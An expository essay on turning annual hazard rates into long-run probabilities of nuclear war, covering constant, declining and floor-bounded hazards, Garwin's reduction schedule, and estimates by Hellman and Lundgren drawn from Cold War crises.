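# Estimating long-run catastrophe risk from annual hazard rates that cannot be measured

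## From a yearly risk to a long-run probability

A long-run catastrophe estimate is the chance that a disaster happens at some point over decades or centuries. Nuclear war is the best-known case. No large nuclear war has ever happened, so analysts cannot count how many occur per century. They usually start instead from the risk in a single year and work out how it accumulates. Politicians, scientists and campaigners have argued this way since about 1960, often concluding that nuclear war is bound to happen sooner or later. The mathematics behind that conclusion is short, and most of the disagreement is about one of its assumptions.

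### The arithmetic

The annual hazard, written h, is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, given that it has not happened before. The horizon is the number of years over which the risk accumulates. The easiest route from one year to many is to follow the chance that nothing happens. With a hazard of h, the world has a chance of 1 − h of getting through the first year. To get through two years it must get through the first and then the second, which gives (1 − h) × (1 − h). The chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n, and the probability of catastrophe within the horizon is whatever remains:

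1 − (1 − h)^n

If the risk were 1% a year, for example, the probability of a catastrophe would be 9.6% over 10 years, 63.4% over 100 years and 99.3% over 500. Adding up the yearly risks would give 10%, 100% and 500%, which is close for 10 years, much too high for 100 and impossible for 500. Adding fails because the second year's 1% applies only to the 99% of cases in which no catastrophe happened in the first year, the third year's to a slightly smaller share, and so on.

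People still reason from a constant hazard. The physicist David Gross told a meeting of the German Physical Society that the risk of nuclear war had risen from 1% to about 2% a year and that "the half-life of humanity" was around 35 years, according to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*. The half-life here is the time it takes for the probability of a nuclear war to reach 50%, which is about 34 years at a constant 2% a year. The average wait is longer, 50 years, because a few possible waits are very long. Calling it the half-life of *humanity* also assumes that a nuclear war would kill everyone. James Scouras, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, disagrees. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), he finds no credible scenario in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the earth.

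The hazard may also differ from one year to the next. If h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the same reasoning gives the general form, one minus the product of the yearly survival probabilities:

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

The formula with the exponent covers the special case in which every year carries the same hazard, so anyone who uses it to turn a yearly risk into a risk over a decade or a century is assuming a constant hazard. Scouras states this assumption openly when he applies the formula to the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate of a 20% yearly chance of nuclear terrorism against an American or European city. He notes that if the yearly chance stays constant, the chance of an attack within a decade is roughly 90%.

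### The argument that nuclear war is inevitable

The argument has three premises: the annual hazard never reaches zero, it does not fall, and time is unlimited. Together they prove the conclusion. Suppose the hazard never drops below some floor, say 0.1% a year. The chance of surviving n years is then at most 0.999^n, which falls below one half after about 700 years, below 1% after about 4,600, and keeps shrinking towards zero. With a lower floor, the decline takes longer, but the chance of survival still approaches zero. The hazard can vary from year to year, as long as it stays above the floor.

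Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, set out the argument most fully in 1985 in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*. He divided the world into two states, armed defence and global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could move from one to the other and back, as it did in 1914 and 1918. He argued that, after their invention, the world should plan as if global war were an "absorbing state", which in probability theory is a state that can be entered but not left. He compared the situation to a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and is then shot. The chance of being shot within n tosses is 1 − (0.5)^n, which reaches 99.9999% by the twentieth toss. If the game uses a six-chambered revolver instead of a coin, the player survives longer on average but still eventually dies.

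John Strachey, a British Member of Parliament, had reached a similar view without the algebra. In *The British Attitude to Deterrence* (1961), he granted that stronger deterrent forces could lower the chance of war in any given year, but thought the world could gain only "a stay of execution" by pursuing the arms race. He was right about a one-off improvement if the hazard is constant afterwards. Halving a small hazard doubles the average wait for war, but war remains certain eventually.

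Few people dispute the premise that the hazard stays above zero. Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, points out that eliminating every existing weapon would still leave the knowledge of how to build new ones, and opponents of the inevitability argument tend to agree. The premise of unlimited time is harder to accept. A hazard of 0.025% a year makes war certain in the limit, but the probability over the next century is only about 2.5%, and a government planning for that century learns very little from the limit. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, a recent defence of long-run inevitability, concedes that if the yearly probability is low enough, humanity may solve the problem before war breaks out, or something else may destroy it first. Rendall doubts that the world has that long. He thinks an annual risk near one in a hundred is more likely than one near one in a million, and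 at one in a hundred, war becomes nearly certain within a few centuries.

The remaining premise is that the hazard does not fall. Scouras includes it when he writes that a very low "(nondecreasing)" annual likelihood brings near certainty of catastrophe over enough years. Many statements of the argument leave out the word "nondecreasing".

### Snow's certainty

The most quoted of those statements is attributed to C. P. Snow, the British novelist and former scientist. According to *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023), Snow said in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", but Nye gives no source for the phrase. Snow may have used it somewhere, but his best-known treatment of the subject, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, makes a narrower claim in different words. He told his audience that scientists know "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough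 states make enough of these weapons, some of them will blow up, through accident, folly or madness.

Snow attached the ten-year limit to a condition. Either the powers would accept a restriction on nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, or the arms race would accelerate. If it accelerated, he expected China and several other states to have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and within ten years "some of those bombs are going off". He thought a restriction carried a finite risk and an accelerating arms race "a certainty of disaster". So he predicted explosions, not necessarily a war, and only if the powers failed to agree on a restriction. No nuclear bomb exploded outside a test during that decade, but his condition had partly lapsed by then, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to ban all but underground tests.

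Snow also conflated two claims that need very different evidence. The claim that some bomb will go off eventually requires only that the hazard stay above a fixed level greater than zero, however low. His claim that it will happen within ten years requires a high hazard, about 37% a year for a 99% probability if the hazard is constant. He could not get that figure from the statistics of large numbers. Hellman's milder statement, that many small daily risks make war "virtually inevitable" over a century, also lacks the yearly figure it needs. A 99% probability over that time would require about 4.5% a year, and he does not derive a yearly rate.

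By the 1980s, opponents of the arms race commonly called nuclear war a mathematical certainty. *Nuclear weapons* (1984), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper archived by Papers Past, said that nuclear war "by design or accident" was one already. Nye quotes Helen Caldicott, the Australian paediatrician who led Physicians for Social Responsibility, as saying in the same year that the build-up of weapons would make it one. Caldicott (1984) was more careful in *We the People*, a lecture to students in Oregon, where she said that war could start by accident on any day and was "almost inevitable" unless people rose up together to stop it. Hellman also used the phrase, for World War III "on our current path". As a forecast, the claim holds only if nobody changes that path. Caldicott and Hellman both meant to change it, and for them the certainty was a reason to act.

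### Nye's loaded dice

Nye thinks the coin is the wrong comparison because coin tosses are independent, whereas human interactions are "more like loaded dice". He argues that the probability of nuclear war was high in 1962 but lower in 1963 because the Cuban Missile Crisis had taught or frightened the leaders who lived through it. He allows that purely accidental war might fit the coin-toss model, but says such wars are rare and might stay limited. He had made the same case for general readers in *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022).

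Both versions contain an error in the campaigners' arithmetic. As Nye presents it, a 1% chance of war in forty years grows to 99% after eight thousand years. But eight thousand years contain two hundred forty-year periods, so the chance would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Reaching 99% would take about 18,000 years. The error does not affect Nye's objection, which is about independence.

Yearly survival probabilities can be multiplied together even if the years depend on one another, because each year's hazard is the probability of catastrophe *given that none has happened before*. The probability that two events both occur always equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. So the probability of surviving both 1962 and 1963 is the probability of surviving 1962 times the probability of surviving 1963 given survival in 1962.

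Suppose, using invented numbers, that a grave crisis has a 20% chance of occurring in the first year and that one crisis in four ends in war. The first year's hazard is then 5%. If the world survives a crisis, its leaders become more cautious and the next year's risk is only 0.2%. If there was no crisis, the next year's risk is 1%. These are loaded dice in Nye's sense. The world can avoid war in both years in two ways. It can survive a crisis in the first year and avoid war in the second, with probability 0.15 × 0.998, or it can have no crisis in the first year and avoid war in the second, with probability 0.80 × 0.99. The total probability of avoiding war in both years is 94.17%.

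The product formula has to give the same answer. Among the cases that survive the first year, about 16% have been through a crisis and 84% have not, so the second year's hazard averages 0.87%. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.9913 again gives a two-year survival probability of 94.17%, whereas a constant 5% hazard would have given 90.25%. The 0.87% already reflects the dependence between the years, so the product needs no further correction.

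So Nye's objection leaves the product formula intact but challenges the premise that the hazard does not fall. Anyone who accepts his account of 1962 and 1963 can no longer calculate the long-run chance of avoiding war by raising one year's survival probability to a power. But his account does not show that war is avoidable in the long run, because it describes only a single drop between two years. If leaders forget the lesson after a decade or two and the hazard climbs back, it still stays above some positive minimum, and the proof that war is inevitable still holds. Past events can also raise the hazard. Scouras counts small nuclear wars as dangerous partly because they make larger ones more likely, whereas Nye suggests that a limited accidental war might prompt steps that make a larger one less likely.

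Rendall answers a related objection, that nuclear war is unlike an asteroid impact because it is a human choice. He replies that murder is a human choice too, yet in a city with ten murders a year we can be confident that somebody will be murdered in the next decade, barring drastic change. He is right that the arithmetic is the same for human causes. But the murder rate in his example is steady, and Nye and the campaigners disagree about the drastic change that he sets aside.

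### Why a risk above zero need not become a certainty

A risk can stay above zero in every year and still have no floor, because it can keep falling towards zero. Whether catastrophe is then certain depends on how fast the risk falls. Hellman went further than the proof allows when he wrote that war is inevitable as long as its probability stays above zero, even if that probability varies with time. The table compares three made-up hazards that all begin at 1% and never reach zero.

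| Hazard in successive years | 10 years | 100 years | 500 years | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1/100, 1/101, 1/102, … | 9.2% | 50.3% | 83.5% | 100% |
| 1/10², 1/11², 1/12², … | 5.3% | 9.2% | 9.8% | 10% |

The bottom row refutes the general claim. Each yearly survival probability has the form 1 − 1/k², which equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k². If we multiply these fractions together from k = 10 onwards, nearly all the factors cancel, and the product approaches exactly 9/10. This world faces some risk every year forever, yet it has a 90% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. In the middle row the hazard also keeps falling, but too slowly to stop the long-run probability of survival from approaching zero.

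The rows differ in their cumulative hazard, H, which is the sum of the annual hazards. Since 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), the chance of survival is never larger than e^(−H), so it goes to zero if H grows without limit. If H settles at a finite total, then after some year the remaining hazards add up to less than one. The chance of catastrophe in those remaining years cannot exceed their sum, so some chance of permanent survival is left, provided that no single year before then brings certain disaster.

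Hellman's remedy is a case of this kind. He added a third state to his diagram, a "world beyond war", which the world would never leave. If, for illustration, an armed world has a 1% chance of war and a 1% chance of reaching that state each year, the eventual probability of war is one half, because the two outcomes are equally likely and whichever comes first is final. Seen from today, the hazard in every future year is above zero because the world might still be armed by then, but it falls as that becomes less likely. Whether abolition or anything else could bring about such a state is a policy dispute that can't be settled with algebra.

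None of these declining paths is based on evidence about nuclear weapons, but they show that even a perfectly accurate yearly figure does not determine the long-run probability. The calculation needs both the starting hazard, which is the annual hazard in the first year, and a rule for how the hazard changes afterwards. The simplest rule is to multiply each year's hazard by a fixed number, the reduction factor r, to get the next year's. In a calculation that Nye quotes with approval, Garwin chose a starting hazard of 1% and a reduction factor of 0.8, which gave a 5% chance of nuclear war over all time.

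## How a constant yearly reduction changes the result

Garwin's calculation goes back at least to *Is There A Way Out?* (Harper's, 1985), a discussion of nuclear strategy held at Columbia University's law school. The moderator, the writer Thomas Powers, opened by saying that if the enmity between the United States and the Soviet Union went on long enough, they would have the war they were preparing for. Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, disagreed. "It is not really true that a nuclear war is inevitable," he said. He presented the starting hazard and the yearly reduction as hypotheticals and offered no evidence for either number. He argued that deterrence need not end in war if it was made a little safer every year. He thought 5% was "not bad", since nobody had proposed anything that could change the deterrent relationship in less than fifteen or twenty years.

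Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, built a general model on the same two inputs, a starting probability and an annual reduction factor. They report that a constant reduction factor keeps the eventual probability below 1, whatever the starting probability. The eventual probability goes to 1 if there is no reduction, or if there is a reduction every year but the "reduction proportion" itself decreases at a constant rate. All three results can be proved with little more than the sum of a geometric series.

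### Adding up a shrinking hazard

Suppose the hazard starts at h and each year's value is r times the one before. The cumulative hazard is then

H = h + hr + hr² + hr³ + …

Multiplying every term by r gives the same list without its first term, so rH = H − h. Rearranging gives H = h/(1 − r). Since 1 − r is the annual cut c, the share of the hazard removed each year,

H = h/c

An endless series of yearly risks therefore adds up to a finite total, and this total fixes the eventual probability within narrow limits as long as it is small. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the eventual probability is at most h/c. The chance of surviving all the years is at most e^(−H), which gives the lower limit:

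1 − e^(−h/c) ≤ eventual probability ≤ h/c

In Garwin's example, h is 1% and c is 20%, so h/c is 5%. The lower limit is 4.88%, and multiplying the yearly survival probabilities gives a total risk of 4.89%. His 5% is thus the sum of the yearly hazards, which overstates the total risk by about 0.1 percentage points.

In a later chapter on the risk of nuclear war, Hellman notes that if the same 1% annual risk stayed constant, a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war in a life of about eighty-five years. The probability is 57%. With Garwin's yearly cut, it is 4.9%, both over the child's life and over the lives of the child and all their descendants combined.

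The upper limit h/c is not useful when it exceeds 1. For example, it is 250% if the starting hazard is 50% and the yearly cut is 20%. We can get a tighter limit because 1 − x is never smaller than e^(−x/(1 − x)) and no later hazard is larger than the starting one. The eventual probability is therefore at most 1 − e^(−h/(c(1 − h))), which is below 1 for any h below 1. In the example, this limit is 99.3% and the true value is 94.9%, which leaves about a 5% chance that the catastrophe never happens. This proves the claim about constant reduction, except in the trivial case of a world that is certain to be destroyed in its first year.

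The table gives the eventual probability for other combinations. The last column shows the number of years until nine-tenths of the cumulative hazard has passed.

| Annual cut | Starting hazard 0.1% | Starting hazard 1% | Starting hazard 10% | Years until 90% of H has passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.7% | 4 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 40.2% | 11 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 64.2% | 22 |
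| 5% | 2.0% | 18.2% | 87.2% | 45 |
| 1% | 9.5% | 63.3% | over 99.9% | 230 |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | never |

Nye reports that advocates of abolition object that even if we cut the risk in half every year, it never gets to zero. That is true of the annual risk, but the total can still be small. As the top row shows, if the risk began at 1% and halved every year, the chance of a nuclear war over all time would be just under 2%. Nye replies with his loaded-dice argument, but he did not need it here, because the sum of the annual risks is finite whether or not the years depend on one another.

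### How soon the risk runs out

After n years, the share of the cumulative hazard still to come is r^n. In Garwin's example, this is 11% after ten years and about 1% after twenty. The probability of war within ten years is 4.4%, so most of the 5% "for all time" falls in the first decade. The same calculation, with the current hazard in place of h, gives the probability of eventual war for a world that has avoided it so far. On Garwin's schedule, that probability is about 0.5% after ten years without war and about 0.06% after twenty.

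He remarked that nothing else could change the deterrent relationship in less than fifteen or twenty years. On his schedule, 96% of the cumulative hazard would fall within the first fifteen years and 99% within the first twenty, so nearly all the danger would have passed before any alternative to deterrence could be in place.

A slower cut spreads the risk over a much longer period. If the hazard falls by 1% a year, half of the cumulative hazard is still ahead after 68 years, and 99% of it has passed only after 459 years. An eventual probability based on a 1% cut therefore depends on what governments do for centuries, while one based on a 20% cut mainly concerns people now alive.

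Taken literally, though, Garwin's schedule implies hazards in the distant future that are hard to believe. The hazard would be about one in seven thousand in the twentieth year, one in 5.6 million in the fiftieth and one in 390 billion in the hundredth. It is difficult to imagine any human institution reaching that last figure, let alone anyone confirming that it had. The 5% depends on the hazard continuing to fall towards zero quickly enough, but not on the exact values, because hazards of one in a million or one in a billion add almost nothing to the total over any period that people plan for.

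### When the cuts shrink

People who reduce a risk usually start with the easy measures, and later gains may be smaller. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and the first cut is 20%, as in Garwin's example, but each later cut is a tenth smaller than the one before: 20%, 18%, 16.2% and so on. The hazard still falls every year. After n cuts it is

h × (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − cₙ)

This product has the same form as a survival probability, with cuts in place of hazards, so the same rule applies. If the cuts had an infinite sum, the hazard would fall to zero in the limit. But 20%, 18%, 16.2% and all the later terms add up to only 200%, so the product levels off at about 0.12 and the hazard approaches a floor of about 0.12% a year. Once it is near that floor, each century adds about 12 percentage points to the cumulative hazard, which therefore grows without limit, making eventual catastrophe certain.

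This is the third result that Avenhaus and colleagues report. For it to hold, their "reduction proportion" must be the share of the hazard that is removed, written c here. If they meant the multiplier r, a decreasing value would make the hazard fall ever faster, and the eventual probability would stay below 1. "At a constant rate" could mean that each cut is a fixed percentage smaller than the last, as in the example, or a fixed number of points smaller, but the conclusion is the same. With cuts of 20%, 18%, 16% and so on, the reductions end after ten years, and the hazard stays at 0.31% permanently.

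The next table compares Garwin's schedule with the shrinking cuts. In the middle row, the 20% cuts continue for twenty years and then stop, so the annual risk stays at about 0.012% from then on.

| Cuts to a starting hazard of 1% | 10 years | 100 years | 500 years | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 4.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 20% for twenty years, then none | 4.4% | 5.7% | 10.0% | 100% |
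| 20%, 18%, 16.2%, … | 5.0% | 15.7% | 47.9% | 100% |

After ten years, the three worlds have run nearly the same risk, and somebody living in one of them would find it very hard to tell which it was. Yet one has a 95% chance of lasting peace and the other two have none. The eventual probability of catastrophe is extremely sensitive to what happens to the hazard after it has become small. The probability over a century is much less sensitive, rising by less than one percentage point if the yearly cuts stop after twenty years instead of going on forever.

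A smaller floor takes longer to matter. A floor of 0.01% a year adds about as much cumulative hazard in 500 years as Garwin's whole schedule does over all time, and a floor of 0.001% takes 5,000 years to add that much. For a horizon much shorter than that, h/c is still a good approximation, even though it is badly wrong in the limit.

### Falling to zero too slowly

Whether catastrophe is certain in the long run depends on whether the annual hazards have a finite sum. A floor makes the sum infinite, and so catastrophe certain, but the sum can also be infinite when the hazard approaches zero.

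The standard example is a hazard that falls as 1/n, like the earlier sequence 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on. The first hundred terms are each larger than 1/200, so they add up to more than one half. The next two hundred are each larger than 1/400, so they also add up to more than one half. The same is true of each further block twice as long as the last, so the total grows without limit. War is therefore certain eventually, but it may take thousands of years. The chance of surviving n years is 99/(99 + n), which is one half after 99 years and 1% after 9,801.

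Nye writes that the right human choices can, in principle, bring the probability of nuclear war close to its limit of zero. The long-run risk also depends on how fast that probability falls. If the hazard in year n is 1/n, it drops to about one in ten thousand after ten thousand years, but catastrophe is still certain eventually because the hazard falls too slowly.

A lasting chance of survival is still possible when the yearly cuts shrink, if they shrink slowly enough. In the 1/n case, the first cut is about 1%, and the cut a century later is about 0.5%. If the hazard falls as 1/n² instead, the cuts also shrink towards zero, but each is about twice as large, and the sum of the hazards is finite, so a chance of survival remains. More generally, when the cut in year n is close to a/n for some fixed number a, the hazard falls roughly as 1 over n to the power a, and its sum is finite only if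 a is greater than 1. Cuts that lose a fixed percentage of their size each year shrink far too fast for the sum to be finite.

The finite-sum condition does not require the hazard to fall smoothly either. For example, the hazard in ordinary years might follow Garwin's schedule while every fiftieth year brings a grave crisis with a 2% chance of war. The ordinary years would soon become almost perfectly safe, but the crises alone would make war certain in the long run, because the chance of surviving n of them is 0.98^n, which approaches zero as n grows. Over 500 years, the total probability of war would be about 22%. If each crisis were instead half as dangerous as the one before, the crises would add at most 4 percentage points over all time, and the eventual probability would be about 9%. To keep war from being certain eventually, the crises must also become rarer or less dangerous, fast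 enough for their hazards to have a finite sum.

### Does deterrence need a floor?

Robert Johansen of the World Policy Institute, who took part in the same Harper's discussion as Garwin, argued that deterrence must have some probability of failing in the long run, or it would cease to deter. He thought threats to use nuclear weapons stay credible only if somebody occasionally uses the weapons. If he is right, a government cannot reduce the hazard to zero while it relies on deterrence, so Garwin's schedule is impossible under the policy Garwin was defending.

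Nye accepts part of this. He argues that nuclear weapons can deter only if there is some prospect of their use, deliberate or accidental, which he calls the usability paradox. He adds that history has shown the probability of use need not be very high.

Johansen conflates two probabilities. One is the chance that a state would retaliate if attacked, which must be high enough to frighten the attacker. The other is the chance of a nuclear war in a given year, which also depends on how often anyone is tempted to attack. The chance of retaliation could stay at 90% for a century while states were tempted to attack less and less often, so that the annual hazard kept falling. Garwin seems to have had something like this in mind. He held that deterrence works because each side compares its prospects after a nuclear exchange with its known situation before, and that the Russians need only know that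 they would not survive a war they began.

The argument is stronger for threats that work by creating danger. Nye mentions what the strategist Thomas Schelling called the "threat that leaves something to chance", which deters an adversary through fear that events will get out of control. A state that depends on this fear has a reason to keep some real risk of accidental war in its crises. This sets a fixed floor on the yearly risk only if such crises keep recurring and stay as dangerous. Johansen therefore showed only that Garwin's schedule could fail.

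### Which input matters more

Avenhaus and colleagues used numerical calculations and graphs to compare the effects of the starting hazard and the annual reduction, and they stress the significance of the reduction factor in particular. However, because H = h/c, halving the starting hazard has the same effect as doubling the annual cut, and either change halves the cumulative hazard. Garwin's eventual probability would fall from 4.89% to 2.47% if his starting hazard were 0.5% instead of 1%, or to 2.48% if his annual cut were 40% instead of 20%.

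The comparison looks different if one changes r instead of c. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only an eighth, but halves the cut and so doubles H. Raising r from 0.98 to 0.99 increases it by only about 1%, but also doubles H, because the yearly cut falls from 2% to 1%. On a plot against r, the eventual probability therefore rises steeply as r approaches 1, while the effect of the starting hazard appears modest. Part of that contrast comes from the choice of scale, since a small change in r near 1 is a large proportional change in the cut.

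Unless the starting hazard is reduced to zero, only a yearly cut (c above zero) can keep catastrophe from becoming certain in the long run. In his 1985 article, Hellman wrote that even if the world shifted to a new, lower-risk strategy, "we would not survive in the long run". That holds for a single shift followed by a constant risk, but not for a strategy that makes each year sufficiently safer than the last. Rendall, who cites the 1989 paper, writes that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run "if nothing is done". In the model, avoiding that outcome requires action to reduce the hazard every year.

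Over short horizons, the starting hazard matters more than the size of the yearly cut. If the hazard starts at 1% and falls by 1% of its current value each year, the probability of catastrophe is 9.2% over ten years and 63.3% over all time. Halving the starting hazard or doubling the cut lowers the eventual probability to 39.4% in either case. But halving the starting hazard lowers the ten-year probability to 4.7%, while doubling the cut lowers it only to 8.8%, because the larger cut has no effect in the first year and its effect builds up slowly after that.

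An error of a given size in the yearly cut also distorts the estimate more when the cut is small. Overestimating the cut by one percentage point makes the estimate of H about 5% too low if the true cut is 20%, but 50% too low if it is 1%. If the starting hazard is 1% and the true cut is 0.1%, an analyst who puts the cut at 1% will estimate the eventual probability of catastrophe at 63%, when it is above 99.9%.

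## What can be known about the starting hazard

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war with each other. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, so by 2026 this record covers 77 years. It is the only direct evidence about the starting hazard, and it can count only against values that are too high.

### What 77 years without a war rule out

If the annual hazard had been the same throughout, the chance of 77 years without a war would have been (1 − h)^77. At 10% a year that chance is about 0.03%, so we can dismiss a constant hazard of that size. Statisticians usually draw the line at the hazard that would make the record a one-in-twenty fluke. Solving (1 − h)^77 = 0.05 gives

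h = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 3.8%

The 95% upper limit on the annual hazard after n years without an event is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

There is no matching lower limit. The chance of a record this clean is 46% if the hazard is 1% a year, 93% if it is 0.1%, 99% if it is 0.01% and 100% if it is zero. Lower hazards always fit better, but the record is only about twice as likely at 0.01% as at 1%. Over the next century, a constant hazard of 0.01% would mean a 1% chance of war, while a constant 1% would mean a 63% chance. The upper limit would fall to 1% only after about 300 years without a war, and to 0.1% after about 3,000.

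The 3.8% is also a limit on the average hazard over the whole period, but the calculation requires the current hazard. Anyone who thinks the danger changed fundamentally ten years ago can use only the years since then as evidence, and ten years without a war are compatible with a constant annual hazard of up to 26%.

A single best estimate of the hazard requires an assumption beyond the record itself. In Bayesian statistics, this assumption is the prior, a set of weights on the possible values of the hazard. The statistician then adjusts the weights according to how probable each value makes the observed record. There are several standard priors for a quantity about which nothing is known. If every hazard between 0 and 100% starts with equal weight, the average after 77 clean years is 1.3%. If the weights follow the Jeffreys prior, a common choice that favours values near 0 and 100%, the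 average is 0.6%. The first estimate is about twice the second, although neither prior contains any information about nuclear war.

The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because only survivors can examine it. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone who checks will find no past war whether the hazard was 10% or zero, so the record is no evidence of how large the hazard was. The problem is smaller if, as Scouras holds, people would survive. If a war would have left half as many people to study the question, correcting for this raises the upper limit on the hazard from 3.8% to 4.6%. If it would have left a tenth as many, the limit rises to 6.6%. Philosophers disagree about whether the correction is legitimate.

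### Hellman's chain of events

To learn more, analysts study events that stopped short of war. Safety engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident by splitting the accident into a chain of smaller failures, some common enough to count, and multiplying the probabilities along the chain. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Hellman applied this method to only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba. He later explained each factor in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students at Stanford University.

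| Step | Hellman's value | Basis | Yearly chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three such events in 50 years | 6% |
| It turns into a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did | 2% |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Opinions of people involved in 1962 | 0.2% to 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | Judgement | 0.02% to 0.5% |

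The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe.

Two ranges from this chain circulate as Hellman's estimate. Scouras lists a 0.2% to 1% annual chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. In a short statement the same year, Hellman gave a 0.02% to 0.5% annual chance of a full-scale nuclear war. The lower range is the appropriate one for a global catastrophe. If it held constant for a century, the probability of such a war would be between 2% and 39%.

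The chain contains less evidence than its four steps suggest. Multiplying three events in fifty years by one crisis in three events gives one crisis in fifty years. The number of events cancels out, so Hellman would have reached the same result if he had counted six. The 2% therefore comes from a single crisis, and one occurrence in fifty years is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman allows that 1% or 4% would also be arguable, but that range is much too narrow.

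Hellman had only opinions for the third step. Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's estimate because the White House did not know in 1962 that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to think Bundy underrated the danger, but it does not show that the right figure is at least 10%. Kennedy did not know about these weapons either. Taking Bundy's 1% as the optimistic value lowers the bottom of Hellman's range for full-scale war from 0.02% to 0.002% a year.

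There are no data for the fourth step. Hellman suspected that Kennedy meant full-scale war, in which case the step is unnecessary and the range of 0.2% to 1% already applies to full-scale war. He kept the step to avoid seeming alarmist. Hellman (2022) later estimated the chance that a crisis like that of 1962 would end in full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%. The last two steps of his 2008 chain had together given a range of 1% to 25%, so his minimum rose tenfold even though no comparable crisis had happened in between.

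Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it leaves out every trigger except Cuba. Leaving out triggers makes an estimate too low, but overestimating the remaining factors can outweigh that. He also picked Cuba because the worst crisis happened there. If he had counted equally grave crises anywhere in the world, he would probably still have found one in fifty years.

Andrew Bennett, a political scientist at Georgetown University, makes a more cautious case for learning from near misses. He thinks they cannot give precise estimates, because secrecy keeps the list of known cases incomplete and biased, but that a better list could help set a lower bound on the risk. A longer list sets a minimum number of close calls, but a minimum hazard also requires an estimate of how likely each one was to end in war, which Kennedy and Bundy disagreed about.

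### Lundgren's three pathways

Hellman followed only one route to nuclear war. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) used Bayesian statistics to estimate the probability of three routes over the whole Cold War: a crisis that leads directly to nuclear war, an accident or false alarm that one side mistakes for an attack, and a general conventional war that turns nuclear.

To estimate the risk from crises, he averaged Kennedy's opinion with Bundy's, which gave a 21.3% chance of war in 1962. He assumed that nuclear war would have required a major provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would have led to it. He treated all the other crises of the Cold War combined as equal in danger to a second Cuban crisis. None of the crises involved a major provocation, so he lowered his estimate to 7.5% for Cuba, 7.5% for the others combined, and 14.3% for all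 of them together. If the danger lay instead in the many small provocations that did happen, such as the blockade and the shooting down of an American spy plane, the figure is 19.7%.

To estimate the risk of accidental war, Lundgren gave each known mishap a weight. A false warning of a missile attack counted five times as much as an ordinary mishap during a crisis, because leaders would have had fifteen minutes or less to find the error. The weights added up to 100, and among these mishaps he found one case in which a side mistook a mishap for an attack. From this he estimated a 34.9% chance of accidental war during the Cold War.

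The single mistake was the alarm of September 1983, when Soviet satellites seemed to show five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. Lundgren still counts this as a mistake, because Petrov had no technical evidence for his report and Soviet procedure required him to treat the warning as real. Without this incident, the estimated risk of accidental war falls by more than half, from 34.9% to 14.6%. Someone who thinks Petrov was just doing his job would get a similarly low figure.

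Other researchers had already tried to estimate this risk, although Hellman believed nobody had analysed the risk of deterrence before him. Lundgren cites Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott, academics who used American false-alarm data in the 1980s to estimate that the chance of inadvertent nuclear war during a thirty-day crisis was about 50%. Lundgren's own estimates are lower.

For conventional war, he started from the nine general wars among the great powers between 1495 and 1945 and assumed that, without nuclear weapons, each peaceful year would carry a 2.5% chance of a new one. He first guessed that nuclear weapons had prevented 50% of such wars, and sixty-six years without a general war raised that estimate to 64.8%. The 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 99.94%, so those sixty-six years hardly narrowed the possibilities. Assuming that 65% of general wars would have turned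 nuclear, he estimated a 19.2% chance of nuclear war by this route.

Lundgren combines the routes in two ways. He estimates that the crises and mishaps that occurred carried a 44.3% chance of nuclear war over the forty-four years of the Cold War, or 1.3% a year. The estimate rises to 60.9%, or 2.1% a year, if he adds conventional war and the crises and mishaps that might have happened but did not. His estimates also depend heavily on timing. He puts the chance of war from the Cuban crisis at 14.1%, but at 36.9% if the same crisis had happened after 1976, when both sides were under pressure to launch their missiles on warning of an attack.

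Lundgren tested the 44.3% estimate by halving or doubling his seven main assumptions. If all seven err in the same direction, the result lies between 7.3% and 91.2%, or an annual hazard of about 0.2% to 5.4%. He warns that this range does not justify choosing any figure one likes, and that the average is the best estimate given his model and evidence. That is fair, but the model includes his own guesses about how often a provocation or a mistaken alarm would have ended in war.

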